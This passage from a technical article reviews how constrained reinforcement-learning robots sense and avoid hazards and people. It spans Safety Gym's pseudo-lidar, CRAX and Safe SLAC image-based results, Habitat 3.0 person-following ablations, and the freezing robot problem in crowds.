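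The simulator also rearranges the objects at the start of every episode. No single route avoids the hazards in every layout, so a fixed detour like the one that let a blind robot cross the lava grid would not work. A robot that reaches many targets and incurs few penalties must therefore be responding to its inputs.

### How pseudo-lidar labels each hazard

A real lidar measures the distance to whatever its laser hits, and a vase and a pillar at the same distance return the same number. Safety Gym's default sensor, called *pseudo-lidar*, works differently. It runs through the following steps for one kind of object at a time:

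1. The program looks up the positions of all objects of that kind, say all vases, in the simulator.
2. It works out the direction and distance of each vase from the robot.
3. It divides the circle around the robot into equal sectors and finds the sector that contains the vase.
4. It enters a number for that sector, depending on how near the vase is.
5. It repeats the procedure for hazard zones, pillars and every other kind, and gives each kind a ring of its own.

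The default ring has 16 sectors of 22.5 degrees each and registers only the centres of objects, according to *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (Yu, Xu and Zhang, 2022). Yu, Xu and Zhang later replaced the ring.

Suppose for simplicity that a reading falls steadily from 1 at the robot to 0 at three metres. A vase one metre away and 30 degrees to the left then produces a reading of 0.67 in the second sector of the vase ring. A hazard zone in the same direction but 1.5 metres away produces 0.5 in the second sector of the hazard ring. The network receives these numbers at separate inputs, each of which always represents one kind of object in one direction.

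Each ring is a hazard channel as defined in the first section. The program handles sensing by looking up positions instead of tracing rays, so a pillar can't hide a vase behind it. It also handles recognition by sorting the objects by kind before the network receives any input. The network still has to learn what each ring means for its actions. The rings for targets and for hazard zones have the same format, and only the reward and the cost teach the network to approach one and avoid the other. In the easier Goal environment, for instance, the arena contains a vase that the robot may hit without any cost, so the penalty gives the network no reason to use the vase ring.

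The labels come from the simulator's record of the true state, which a robot in a building does not have. The robot would need a person detector or similar program to produce them, and that program would make mistakes. The readings also leave out any object that is not one of the listed kinds. If somebody added a chair to the arena without adding a ring of readings for chairs, the robot would get the same readings as if the chair were not there.

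### Evidence that policies use the labels

Ray and colleagues compared ordinary PPO and TRPO, two widely used policy-gradient algorithms, with several constrained methods, using three training runs per environment. The Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO learn the penalty weight λ during training, while CPO recalculates the penalty at every update. The researchers divided each result by that of PPO trained without costs. The cost rate below is the average cost per step over all of training, so it includes accidents early in training.

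| Method | Reward, all robots | Cost rate, all robots | Reward, Point | Cost rate, Point | Reward, Doggo | Cost rate, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The two Lagrangian methods came close to the cost limit in almost every environment, while CPO exceeded it in nearly all of them. But as in the doorway example, a robot can reduce its total cost by doing less, without becoming more careful. Averaged over all robots, PPO-Lagrangian earned a quarter of PPO's reward at a quarter of its cost, roughly what one would expect from a robot that attempted a quarter as much. CPO's result with the Point robot is better evidence of avoidance, even though CPO exceeded the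 limit, because the robot earned as much reward as with PPO at half the cost rate.

The results are much clearer after longer training. In CRAX, the later benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, the Point robot also receives lidar readings, and each method trains for 500 million steps instead of 10 million. In the easiest version of Goal, with twelve hazard zones, PPO without a cost limit earned a reward of 36.6 at a cost of 100.4. PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9, which is 6% less reward and about 75% less cost. In Push, a constrained method called FOCOPS cut the cost from 227.7 to 24.4 and earned practically the same reward as PPO, which a robot could not have done by ignoring the hazards and moving less.

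Tomilin and colleagues also plotted single episodes of Goal. The policy trained without penalties drove straight through the hazard zones and reached 33 targets. A constrained policy went around most of the zones and still reached 31.

These results support the conclusion that a penalty can teach a network to act on hazard readings it receives directly, including in layouts it has not met before. They don't show that a penalty can teach a network to find hazards in raw data, since the network was given the readings. Even with labelled readings, a penalty may not be enough. The Doggo robot earned high rewards when it trained without a cost limit, but almost none when it trained with the Lagrangian methods, and it kept its costs down mainly by making little progress. Since its inputs included the labelled readings, the failure lay in learning to walk and avoid hazards at the same time.

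### Finer readings for a stricter limit

The original limit allowed a robot to spend 2.5% of its time in contact with obstacles, which would be unacceptable in most buildings. Yu and colleagues lowered the limit to one violation in 2,000 steps, a fiftieth as many, and decided that the default readings were too coarse for it. They increased the number of sectors from 16 to 64 and switched to *natural lidar*, a Safety Gym option that traces rays from the robot to the surfaces of objects.

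At a distance of one metre, a sector of the old ring spans an arc of about 39 centimetres and a sector of the new one about 10. The rays also add information about shape. A square block with sides of 20 centimetres extends 10 centimetres from its centre to the middle of each side but 14 centimetres to each corner. A robot that senses only the centre has to keep the larger distance on all sides or risk clipping a corner. For round hazard zones of a fixed size, the centre's position is enough.

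The new readings are still labelled. The Point robot in Goal receives 204 numbers: three rings of 64 and twelve numbers about its own motion. The researchers therefore improved how the robot senses hazards, but recognising them is as easy as before.

They report that rich shape information was necessary to meet the strict limit, and argue that a robot with blind spots can't be expected to avoid contact altogether. Their argument is plausible, but they published no comparison of the two sensors under the strict limit. They also changed the number of sectors and the type of lidar together, so their results can't show which change mattered. In a separate test with Safety Gym's unmodified sensor, their method and three earlier results all met the original limit of 2.5%. The default readings are evidently good enough for that limit, but the test doesn't show how far below it a robot could go using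 them.

With the new sensor, the choice of training method made a large difference. Yu and colleagues trained two networks together: the first proposes an action that earns reward, and the second adjusts it to avoid costs. They compared this pair with four other methods and scored each one by

score = min(1, target violation rate / actual violation rate) × reward / reward of an unconstrained method

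A method that meets the limit and gets as much reward as an unconstrained method scores 1. Across twelve Safety Gym tasks and two racing tasks, the pair of networks scored 1.10. A single network of twice the usual size, trained with a learned λ, scored 0.67. FOCOPS scored 0.11 and PPO-Lagrangian 0.04, and both missed the violation target in every Safety Gym task. All four methods received the same readings, so the gaps in score must come from how they learned. Part of the difference was learning speed, because after 10 million steps the large single network had reached 0.89 on the Safety Gym tasks, against 1.04 for the pair.

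### Obstacles in a picture of the track

In the two racing tasks, the network receives a 96-by-96-pixel image of the track from above instead of labelled rings. It also receives eleven numbers about the car's own condition, such as its speed and the angle of its wheels. In one task, the car receives a penalty for leaving the track. In the other, it may leave the track but receives a penalty for hitting obstacles, which appear as red blocks. The program generates a new track for every episode.

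Only the pair of networks met the strict limit by the end of training. It scored 0.57 on the track with obstacles, because the unconstrained method earned much more by driving into them. It scored 1.28 on the other track, where the penalty for leaving the track also helped with the task by keeping the car on course. The unconstrained car often strayed and wasted time.

So a penalty can train a network to avoid obstacles that it receives only as pixels, though the conditions were favourable. The image shows the obstacles from above, so they don't hide one another. They are all the same colour, and the car does not have to estimate its speed from the image.

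### Learning hazards from a first-person camera

Hogewind and colleagues made the test harder by replacing the labelled rings in six Safety Gym environments with 64-by-64-pixel colour images from the robot's point of view. Each image consists of 12,288 numbers and shows nothing behind the robot.

Their method, Safe SLAC, first trains a model that compresses the history of images and actions into a *latent state* of 232 numbers. The robot begins with 60,000 random steps to collect data. The model then learns to infer a latent state z from a sequence of images, and to predict from z what the robot will receive next. Training minimises the sum of four terms:

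−log p(next image | z) − log p(next reward | z) − log p(next cost | z) + D

Each of the first three terms is small when the model assigned a high probability to what happened. D measures the difference between the latent state inferred using the new image and the one predicted without it. A small D means the model can predict how the scene will change.

The third term, which the researchers added to an existing method, also trains Safe SLAC's model to predict the cost. This gives the model a more direct signal for recognising hazards. In ordinary policy-gradient training, the cost only indicates that an action turned out badly, and the part of the network that processes images has to learn from that indirectly. In Safe SLAC, if a blue patch in the lower half of the image regularly precedes a cost, the model can reduce its prediction error by keeping that patch in the latent state. Predicting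 images alone would encourage this less, since a small hazard takes up few pixels. Hogewind and colleagues did not report a version without the cost term, so how much it contributed to the results is unknown.

After this preparation, the robot alternates between collecting experience and learning. One critic estimates future reward from the latent state, a second critic estimates future cost, and the policy learns to maximise the first estimate minus λ times the second. The researchers found that setting λ from the cost critic's biased estimates prevented the robot from learning safe behaviour, so they adjusted λ according to the costs the robot actually incurred in each training episode.

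Under the usual cost limit of 25, Safe SLAC reached a safe policy in nearly all of the six environments. LAMBDA, an earlier method, also learns a model of the world from pixels, but it trains the policy on imagined episodes and assumes the worst cost among several plausible versions of the model. Safe SLAC earned more reward than LAMBDA in the easier Goal environments with the Point and Car robots. In the crowded Goal environment, it needed about 40% more experience to match LAMBDA and then overtook it. With the Doggo robot, it earned far more reward than the other methods but slightly exceeded the cost limit. The researchers then tripled the rate at which λ adapts, which brought the cost within the limit but also lowered the reward.

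In Push, Safe SLAC stayed within the limit but hardly improved at the task, and LAMBDA hardly improved either. Methods that used the labelled readings did much better. Hogewind and colleagues attribute the difference to the box, which blocks the camera while the robot pushes it, so the robot has to rely on what it remembers of the hazards and the target. Pseudo-lidar is unaffected because the program reads positions as if the box were not there. If the explanation is right, the failure is in sensing, and it did not appear with the labelled readings because they gave the robot information that no camera in its position could capture.

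Hazards are still easier to recognise in these images than they would be in a real building. The target area is green and the hazards are blue and purple, so a network can avoid the hazards by learning a few colours, without learning anything about the shape of a vase. The network may therefore be using colour as a shortcut, and tests with the same colours can't show whether it is.

### CRAX compares three kinds of input

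Safe SLAC's results with images and the earlier results with labelled readings come from different algorithms, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the input. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues isolated it by training the same algorithm on the same task with each kind of input.

Two benchmarks came between Safety Gym and CRAX. Safety-Gymnasium (2023) continued Safety Gym's navigation tasks and became the most widely used benchmark of its kind. HASARD (2025), by Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, moved to first-person vision and was built on ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom. CRAX uses harder versions of Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks and HASARD's method of subtracting penalties from the reward at a fixed rate.

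CRAX also runs the simulation on a graphics processor. On the researchers' machine, it ran between 340,000 and about a million steps per second, compared with 3,000 to 20,000 for Safety-Gymnasium. The researchers used this speed to repeat most experiments, including the comparison of inputs, with ten random seeds, and to check how many seeds a reliable result needs. The margin of error averaged 40% of the measured value with three seeds and 22% with five. In two of the tasks, three runs happened to agree so closely that the result looked more certain than it did with twenty. Both Ray and colleagues and Hogewind and colleagues used three seeds, so small differences between methods in their results deserve little weight.

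For the comparison of inputs, the researchers trained PPO and three constrained methods on the easiest level of each task. The robot received one of three inputs:

- a *vector* of numbers, which for the Point robot includes lidar and compass readings;
- an *egocentric* image from a camera mounted on the robot;
- an *allocentric* image from a camera outside the robot, which follows it from above or from the side, or stays fixed over the arena.

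Both kinds of image were 64 by 64 pixels. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, processed one frame at a time. During training, the researchers randomly shifted the frames by a few pixels to make the network less sensitive to exact positions. The cost limit was again 25 per episode. The next table lists the eight tasks and shows where learning from images worked at all.

| Task | Robot | What incurs a cost at the easiest level | Meaningful policy from images |
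|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Point | Entering one of twelve hazard zones | Yes |
| Push | Point | Running into hazards while moving a block | Only from the egocentric camera |
| Circle | Point | Crossing the boundary of the arena | Yes |
| Reach | Two-link arm | Any part of the arm over a flat hazard | No |
| Pathway | Two-legged walker | Stepping into a hazard zone, or falling | No |
| Velocity | Humanoid | Exceeding a speed limit | No |
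| Height | Humanoid | Rising above a set height | No |
| Lift | Six-legged spider | Putting either of two chosen feet down | No |

On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images, not even PPO, which has no cost constraint. On the other three, every method earned less reward from egocentric images than from the vector, and still less from allocentric images. Results also varied more between runs, and the constrained methods were less able to stay within the cost limit, especially with the allocentric camera. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that safe learning from pixels remains an open challenge in CRAX.

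### Hazard recognition or image learning in general

The five failures provide little evidence about hazard detection, because PPO without a cost limit, which only has to do the task, failed too. In Velocity, Height and Lift, the costs depend on how the robot itself moves, so there is no hazard in the surroundings to recognise. A more likely obstacle is that a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. The vector includes the speed of every joint, which a humanoid needs to keep its balance, but a network that receives one small image does not get this information.

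In the three tasks that the robots did learn, PPO again got less reward from images than from the vector, so at least part of the drop in performance comes from the general difficulty of learning from images. The constrained methods also exceeded the limit. Their networks may have failed to pick out the hazards, or they may have steered less accurately around hazards they had picked out. Only Goal and Push test whether a policy can recognise separate hazards, because Circle has only a boundary at this level.

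Policies did worse with the allocentric camera, which follows the robot from above and covers the ground on all sides, than with the camera mounted on the robot, which covers only what lies in front of it. If missing information had been the main problem, the wider view should have helped, so the difficulty more probably lies in extracting the information from the image. Some information may still have been missing, because a camera further away leaves fewer pixels for each hazard, and the images are only 64 by 64 pixels.

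Training settings may also explain part of the gap. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced the maximum size of each policy update in Push, the reward of three constrained methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, while the cost stayed near the limit. They ran these trials with the vector as input and only three seeds. If one setting can more than double the reward with the same input and penalty, settings better suited to images might close some of the gap.

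Other experiments suggest the same. Safe SLAC learned safe behaviour from first-person images in most of its environments with one or two million steps of experience, and the racing car learned from overhead images. Safe SLAC combines many frames in its latent state, and the car also received its speed as a number. The networks in CRAX had neither advantage. However, the CRAX tasks are also harder because their arenas contain more hazards. Tomilin and colleagues did not test model-based methods such as LAMBDA, which they list as future work, so their negative result applies only to methods that learn directly from single frames.

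Training two policies on different inputs could separate the explanations. The first would receive the camera image and exact readings of the robot's own position and speed, so it would only have to find the hazards and the target in the image. The second would also receive the lidar's hazard readings. If the second did much better, recognising hazards would be the bottleneck. If both did equally badly, the cause would lie elsewhere. CRAX would make this test fairly easy because it lets the experimenter choose the inputs to each part of the network separately.

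Even the vector needs checking before it is used as a standard for comparison. Tomilin and colleagues write that all their robots have lidar, but their detailed description mentions lidar and compass readings only for the robots that can move freely across the floor, not for the arm or the walker. It lists 11 input numbers for the arm and 17 for the walker, and refers readers to the published code for the exact contents. If those numbers don't include the positions of the hazards, the arm and the walker can't detect the hazards from the vector, like the blind robot at the doorway.

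### Adding the penalty after the task

In all the experiments so far, the robot learned its task and the penalty together. Ray and colleagues suggested studying what happens when the safety requirements change after training, for example when a trained robot moves to an arena with more hazards. Tomilin and colleagues tested a related case. They trained a policy with PPO on the hardest level of a task, ignoring penalties, and then trained it with a constrained method for the second half of training. They compared this *safety transfer* with constrained training from the start and with a curriculum that moved from the easiest level to the hardest.

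Transfer helped in only one of the four reported tasks, Pathway. There, constrained training from the start produced an overly cautious walker that left much of its cost budget unused, and the transferred policies made better use of it. In Goal, neither transfer nor the curriculum improved on ordinary training. In Height, only the curriculum helped. In Reach, the curriculum helped nearly every method, but after transfer every method except FOCOPS exceeded the budget.

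Unconstrained training does not teach a policy to respond to a hazard that neither blocks its way nor affects its reward. In Reach, the arm can pass over the flat hazards freely, so the first half of training reinforces movements regardless of whether they cross a hazard. Training with the penalty then has only half the usual time to correct those movements. This may be why transfer failed in Reach, although the researchers say only that unconstrained policies seem to struggle to adapt.

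These trials used the vector as input. Transfer might work differently with images, because a network that has already learned to find targets in a picture would not have to learn to process images from scratch once the penalty begins. But it might also have learned to discard the hazards as irrelevant. A classifier trained on the network's internal activations before and after the penalty is added could show whether those activations still represent the hazards.

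## Robots near people, with sensors removed one at a time

Most of the hazards in Safety Gym and its successors stay in one place, and none of them is a person. A household robot has to deal with people who turn round, come through doors and step backwards without looking, and it often has to stay close to them to be useful. Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) presented a simulator for such robots in *Habitat 3.0*. To measure how much each sensor helps, they trained a robot to follow a person around a home, along with versions that each lacked one input, and compared how often each version ran into the person.

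### Following a person at one to two metres

The robot is a simulated Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. In each test it starts at least five metres from a person, in a home that was not used in its training. It has to find the person and then follow one to two metres away, facing them. The person is an animated figure that walks the shortest route between randomly chosen points and does not react to the robot. Both can move at up to 2.5 metres per second, a jogging pace. A test episode lasts at most 1,500 steps, or about a minute, and ends if the robot and the person collide.

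The full version of the robot has three inputs:

- a *depth camera* on its arm, which records the distance to whatever is in front of it over a field of view of 55 degrees;
- a *person detector*, a single number that indicates whether the person is in the camera's frame;
- the person's *position*, given as distance and direction from the robot, which is available at all times, even through walls.

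The simulator computes the last two inputs from the true state, so both are hazard channels and both are error-free. A real robot could get an equally accurate position input only if the person carried a tracking device.

The reward also depends on the true distance. Let Δₜ be the length in metres of the shortest walkable route between robot and person at step t. The distance term is

- Δₜ − Δₜ₋₁ if Δₜ is at most 1, so the robot gains by moving away;
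- 2 if Δₜ is between 1 and 2;
- Δₜ₋₁ − Δₜ if Δₜ is more than 2, so the robot gains by coming closer.

Within three metres of the person, the robot also receives a reward of up to 3 per step for facing them. It loses 0.1 at every step, which encourages it to search quickly, and gets a bonus of 10 if it follows the person well for at least 400 steps.

A robot that follows well therefore earns up to 4.9 per step. If it moves from 1.05 metres to 0.95 metres, the distance term drops from 2 to −0.1. A collision ends the episode, so the robot loses everything it could still have earned, which may amount to hundreds of steps at 4.9 each. Puig and colleagues added no other penalty for collisions, either in the reward or as a separate signal. The implicit penalty is large early in a successful episode and small near its end. It is also the robot's main incentive to keep its distance. A robot that stands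 still and faces the person earns 2.9 per step at both 0.9 and 2.5 metres, so only the risk of losing the rest of the episode makes the closer position worse.

The policy is a recurrent network, which can retain information from earlier images. Puig and colleagues trained it for about 200 million steps in 37 homes and tested it in 10 others, with three random seeds for each set of inputs.

### Collisions with each set of inputs

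The table shows the results and those of a hand-written controller that has a map of the home. The last column divides the share of episodes with a collision by the share in which the robot found the person. This is a rough measure of danger per encounter because it assumes that nearly all collisions happen after the robot finds the person.

| Inputs | Found the person | Time spent following, as a share of the possible time | Episodes ending in a collision | Collisions per person found |
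|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 97% | 44% | 51% | 0.53 |
| No person detector | 98% | 37% | 64% | 0.65 |
| No depth camera | 94% | 19% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Colour images instead of depth | 96% | 38% | 55% | 0.57 |
| No position | 76% | 29% | 48% | 0.63 |
| Hand-written controller with a map | 100% | 51% | 52% | 0.52 |

The robot without a depth camera collided most often, even though it received the person's exact distance and direction at every step. It had no input showing walls or furniture. Puig and colleagues explain that depth images show the robot where there is free space, and that its memory retains this for when it has to get out of the way. If a person walks straight at the robot, it should reverse when the floor behind it is clear and turn aside when a sofa is there. Without depth images, these two situations can produce identical inputs, so the aliasing concerns the escape route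 rather than the person's position.

Without the person detector, the share of collisions rose from 51% to 64%. The robot still received the person's position, but that input ignores walls, so it doesn't distinguish a person 1.5 metres away in the next room, who is no danger, from one at the same distance in the same room, who may be about to walk into the robot. The detector can tell the two apart whenever the camera points in the person's direction. In principle, the network could often have done the same by checking whether the depth image showed something at the reported distance and direction. The extra collisions suggest that training did not teach it to do this reliably. If so, the robot sensed the person but failed to recognise them, and the single number from the detector partly made up for that failure.

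Replacing depth with colour images made little difference. The increase from 51% to 55% is about as large as the spread between training runs, so it is weak evidence that the network had trouble judging distance from colour.

The version without the position input had the lowest collision rate, at 48%, but it found the person in only 76% of episodes and so had fewer chances to collide. Per person found, it collided more often than the version with all three inputs. Some of these robots wandered at random to find the person, and others turned on the spot until the detector fired. They also tended to lose people who walked into another room. The doorway robot that seldom set off also had a low collision rate because it had fewer chances to collide.

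Every version in the comparison had the detector, the position or both, so none had to recognise a person from images alone. Each version also trained without the input it lacked, so the results show only what training can achieve with the remaining inputs. A robot that trained with all three and then lost one in operation might do much worse, because its network would never have trained without it.

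### A controller with a map collides just as often

The hand-written controller has the person's current location and a map of the home. It takes the shortest route towards the person when it is more than 1.5 metres from them, and backs away when it is closer. It never fails to detect the person or mistakes a wall for free space, yet it collided in 52% of episodes, about the same share as the learned policy.

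This makes it hard to attribute most of the learned policy's collisions to poor perception. Even when the robot knew where everything was, it still had collisions when the person kept walking regardless, the robot had to stay within two metres, and the home had narrow passages. A robot and a person moving towards each other at full speed close a 1.5-metre gap in 0.3 seconds. A reversing robot can keep its distance only until it reaches a wall.

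But a well-informed robot could achieve a rate lower than 52%. The controller follows a crude rule and doesn't predict where the person will go next, so a better planner with the same map might avoid many of these collisions. The controller and the learned policy may also collide equally often for different reasons. The controller may back into corners that the learned policy avoids, while the learned policy may miss people whom the controller would have detected. Reducing perception errors might therefore still help the learned policy, and the versions with fewer sensors show that adding errors hurts it.

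A second task in the same simulator shows how much the available actions matter. A robot and a person tidy a house together, and if they collide, the robot loses 5 points and the episode ends. The robot chooses among ready-made skills, such as going to an object or picking it up, and simple moves forwards, backwards, left and right. When tested with the simulated partners from its training, it collided in 12% of episodes. The share rose to 18% without the person's position and to 32% without the simple moves. These figures are only a rough guide because the results varied so much. The program also interrupts any skill when the robot comes within 1.5 metres of the person, so the version without the position input still benefited from a built-in proximity check based on the true state.

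Thirty volunteers then controlled the human figure with a mouse and keyboard. The robot collided with them in 12% or 13% of episodes, depending on how it had been trained. Puig and colleagues observed that the volunteers reacted to the robot more than the simulated partners did and often moved aside to let it pass.

### Inferring a person's movement from the robot's history

A robot that can't receive a person's position may be able to infer how the person is moving from its own recent sensor inputs and actions. *Following the Human Thread in Social Navigation* (Scofano, Sampieri et al., 2024) trains a robot to do this in two stages. In the first, an encoder receives the person's true locations over the previous 20 steps, about 0.8 seconds, and compresses them into 128 numbers. The policy receives these numbers along with its camera inputs, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains the encoder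 and the policy together.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the policy and train another network, the adapter, to predict the encoder's 128 numbers from the robot's recent inputs and actions, minimising the squared difference between the two networks' outputs. After training, the robot no longer needs the true locations, but a detector still labels the person by drawing a box around them whenever they are in view.

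This robot found the person in 91% of episodes, compared with 76% for Puig and colleagues' version without the position input. But it also collided in more episodes, 57% compared with 48%. Scofano and colleagues point out that it had more opportunities to collide because it followed the person for 390 steps on average, compared with 218. When they ended each test after 400 steps of following, the two robots collided in 39% and 38% of episodes.

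Giving the robot the person's true locations instead of the adapter's estimate did not make it safer either. It collided in 61% of episodes, compared with 57% when it used the estimate. Better information about the person's recent movement evidently helped the robot more with finding and following them than with keeping clear of them.

The adapter also failed to recover the person's distance and direction from the robot. The robot then took more than 700 steps to find the person, instead of about 450, and afterwards stayed about four metres away on average. Scofano and colleagues suggest that the robot's history no longer determines where the person is once the person has gone behind a wall.

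### Collisions that depend on the person

Changing the simulated person's behavior had a much larger effect than changing the robot's information. Scofano and colleagues ran the trained policy with simulated people who behaved differently from those in training.

In one test, the person also tried to avoid the robot, using a standard algorithm in which each party normally makes half the correction needed to prevent a collision. Collisions fell from 57% of episodes to 37%, although the robot used the same policy and found and followed the person about as much as before. In another test, the person walked at half speed. Collisions fell to 13%, and the robot completed the whole task in 70% of episodes, up from 43%. The robot spent less of the possible time at the right distance, so reduced exposure may explain part of the drop in collisions, but hardly all of it. Half of Habitat's top speed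 is 1.25 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace, so the high collision rates in the standard test partly reflect people who walk unusually fast and don't try to avoid the robot.

The researchers also watched 100 failed episodes and sorted them by cause:

- in 28, there was no room for the robot to avoid the collision;
- in 25, the person came round a blind corner or hit the robot from the side;
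- in 22, the robot backed away but still collided;
- in 22, the robot never found the person;
- in 3, the robot walked straight into the person.

Excluding the unsuccessful searches, 78 of these failures were collisions. In 25 of them, the robot failed to sense a person in its blind spot, and a wider field of view would probably have prevented some of these. In the 28 where the robot had no room to avoid the person, it needed to act before it entered the narrow passage, because recognising the hazard at the last moment would not have helped. In the 22 that happened while the robot was backing away, it had responded to the person, but not well enough. Only the 3 frontal collisions look like a failure to recognise or react to somebody in plain view. The detector had already marked the person in the image, which makes this low number less impressive.

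Adding noise to the sensors produced another misleading improvement. When the detector's boxes contained errors and the robot had trained briefly to adapt to them, it collided in only 28% of episodes, but it also found the person less often and spent less time following them. Scofano and colleagues attribute the lower collision rate to this reduced interaction, not to more careful behaviour.

### Labelled people and unlabelled points

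Liu, Xia and colleagues (2024) argue in *HEIGHT* that even a robot that only has to get past people, instead of following them, should treat them differently from furniture and walls. A person may step aside or change direction, while a wall stays where it is. Their policy therefore receives a list of detected people, with their positions relative to the robot, and a separate set of points marking the surfaces of static obstacles. As in Habitat, people are labelled for the network.

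The network processes the list with *attention*, a mechanism that computes a weight for each person and gives people with higher weights more influence on the robot's action. One attention module models how each person affects the robot, and another models how people affect one another. A recurrent part tracks changes over time.

Liu and colleagues chose this design partly because a policy that receives raw images or laser points has to train on realistic pedestrians, which are difficult and expensive to simulate. If the policy receives only people's positions, even a crude simulator can provide the same input as a real corridor, as long as a separate program detects the people in the corridor. The researchers add slight noise to the positions during training to prepare the policy for that program's errors. In simulation, the list also includes each person's velocity. They leave it out on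 the real robot because it is hard to measure accurately, so the deployed policy has to infer movement from successive positions.

They report that the policy outperformed earlier methods in obstacle layouts it had not trained on, and that attention kept collisions low as the number of people grew. But the list leaves out anyone the detector misses.

*End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite design. A two-legged Unitree G1 robot receives raw lidar points, which a network compresses into 64 numbers. The robot also receives its own recent movements and the walking speed an operator has requested. None of these inputs marks a person, so a person's leg and a table leg both appear only as clusters of points.

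One of the training costs acts before the robot gets too close. Let h be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required minimum. The rule, adapted from a technique called a *control barrier function*, demands that

hₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − β) hₖ

for a fixed fraction β. If β is 0.2, a robot with one metre to spare may use up at most 20 centimetres of it in the next step, then at most 16, and so on. The cost is the amount by which an action is predicted to break this rule. A robot that runs at a wall therefore incurs a cost while it is still some way off. Since the program takes the nearest point from the lidar scan, the penalty depends only on obstacles that the policy's own sensor has picked up, unlike a penalty computed from the simulator's full state.

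One reward, by contrast, depends on the robot's distance from people. It is highest at 1.2 metres, a distance Wang and colleagues took from research on personal space. To earn it consistently without keeping the same distance from pillars, the network would have to recognise people by their shape or movement. The experiments don't test whether it learned to do this, and other rewards discourage fast approaches to any obstacle.

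In simulated trials among moving human-like figures, the robot succeeded in 86% of 30 attempts. A policy trained with a simple penalty for coming close succeeded in 56%, and one trained with a constraint but without the rewards for comfort succeeded in 70%. Wang and colleagues give no separate collision rate, so the remaining 14% may include failures other than collisions. The gain from 70% to 86% amounts to about five trials. Its cause is unclear because the paper describes the 70% policy once as lacking only the comfort rewards and once as using a cost based on distance alone.

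The researchers measured closeness directly only among static obstacles. Over ten runs, the robot spent 0.8 seconds within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, compared with 1.7 seconds under the policy with the simple penalty. In a demonstration, the physical robot avoided a person who suddenly approached from behind, where a forward-facing camera would have missed them. This supports using an all-round sensor, but it doesn't establish that the network recognises people. To move away from an approaching object, the robot only needs to detect that something is getting closer. It needs to recognise people if it should treat them differently from other objects, for example by keeping a greater distance or expecting them to change course.

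### Several people in one home

*Robots Ask the Way* (Sacco, Scofano and colleagues, July 2026) extends Habitat to homes with several people, only one of whom the robot is looking for. When the robot meets someone else, it can ask whether they have seen that person. The reply may include where and when the speaker saw the person and which way the person was heading, and a separate network uses it to estimate where the person is now. People are labelled here too. The robot receives depth images and a detector's output, and the simulator identifies each person without error.

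Each person in this version has a 25% chance of ignoring the robot for a whole episode, and otherwise avoids it. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision. Sacco and colleagues used the first-stage form of Scofano and colleagues' earlier method, which received people's true movements instead of estimating them.

| Method | Standard test | Three people | Three people at half speed |
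|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recurrent policy | 64% | 80% | 49% |
| With people's true movements | 76% | 81% | 53% |
| With questions and answers | 51% | 73% | 42% |

The robot with the most information about how people were moving collided most often in all three settings, though the gap was small with three people present. The robot that asked questions collided least often, and it didn't achieve this by staying away from people. It also found the right person in 78% of episodes in the standard test, compared with about 70% for the others.

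It is less obvious why answers about one person's whereabouts should prevent collisions. Sacco and colleagues suggest that asking brings the robot close to many people during training, which gives it more practice at avoiding them. That practice may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the benefit appeared only when the researchers first trained the robot without the separate network and then added the network for another 70 million steps. A robot that could receive the same messages but lacked the network collided in 68% of episodes, and one trained with the network from the beginning collided in 71%.

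Sacco and colleagues also hid parts of the answers from the trained robot. This test differed from the one Puig and colleagues ran because the policy had been trained with the input that was then hidden. Hiding any one part raised collisions from 51% to between 55% and 61%. The policy evidently depended on the answers, although some of the increase may have occurred because it had not been trained on incomplete ones.

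The researchers consider many collisions unavoidable when three people move at full speed, because the homes are too small. Halving everybody's speed again reduced collisions far more than any change of method did.

### Freezing in a crowd

A robot can also fail near people by being too cautious. In a crowd, it may classify every possible movement as unsafe and stop, or turn back and forth without making progress. This is called the *freezing robot problem*, a name from 2010 work by Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause.

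*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes one cause of freezing as an explosion of uncertainty. Suppose two people, each half a metre wide, walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor three metres wide. The robot assumes that each person could drift up to half a metre per second to either side. Two seconds ahead, each person could be anywhere in a strip 2.5 metres wide, and the two strips together cover the corridor. A better detector would locate both people more precisely now, but two metres of each strip's width come from uncertainty about where the person will move next.

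Even perfect prediction of each person's path would not solve the problem, according to the same paper. If the two people would walk straight on without the robot there, leaving gaps too narrow for it, an accurate forecast of those paths shows no way through. But one of them would probably move over once the robot kept to one side. To plan for this, the robot needs a model of how people respond to its movements. The paper therefore describes a model of joint avoidance as necessary for moving effectively through dense crowds. Trautman and Krause's method, called *interactive Gaussian processes* in *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020), assumes that people and robots cooperate to create paths they can all follow.

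Penalties for closeness can make a learned policy too cautious, just as a high penalty weight makes the doorway robot wait for ever. The reward in Habitat discourages this, because a robot that stands still loses the person and is penalised 0.1 per step. Standing still would also be unsafe there, since the standard simulated person walks into a stationary robot.

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a program designed to keep a robot out of places where it would freeze. The program predicts where pedestrians are going, marks the area where the robot could get stuck or be in the way, and steers around it. It also limits how sharply the robot turns, because a robot with a narrow field of view could otherwise lose sight of people it needs to avoid. Combined with a learned policy for avoiding collisions, the program reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios,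 by the researchers' own measurements. It needs a way around the crowd, so it should help less when people fill a corridor from wall to wall.

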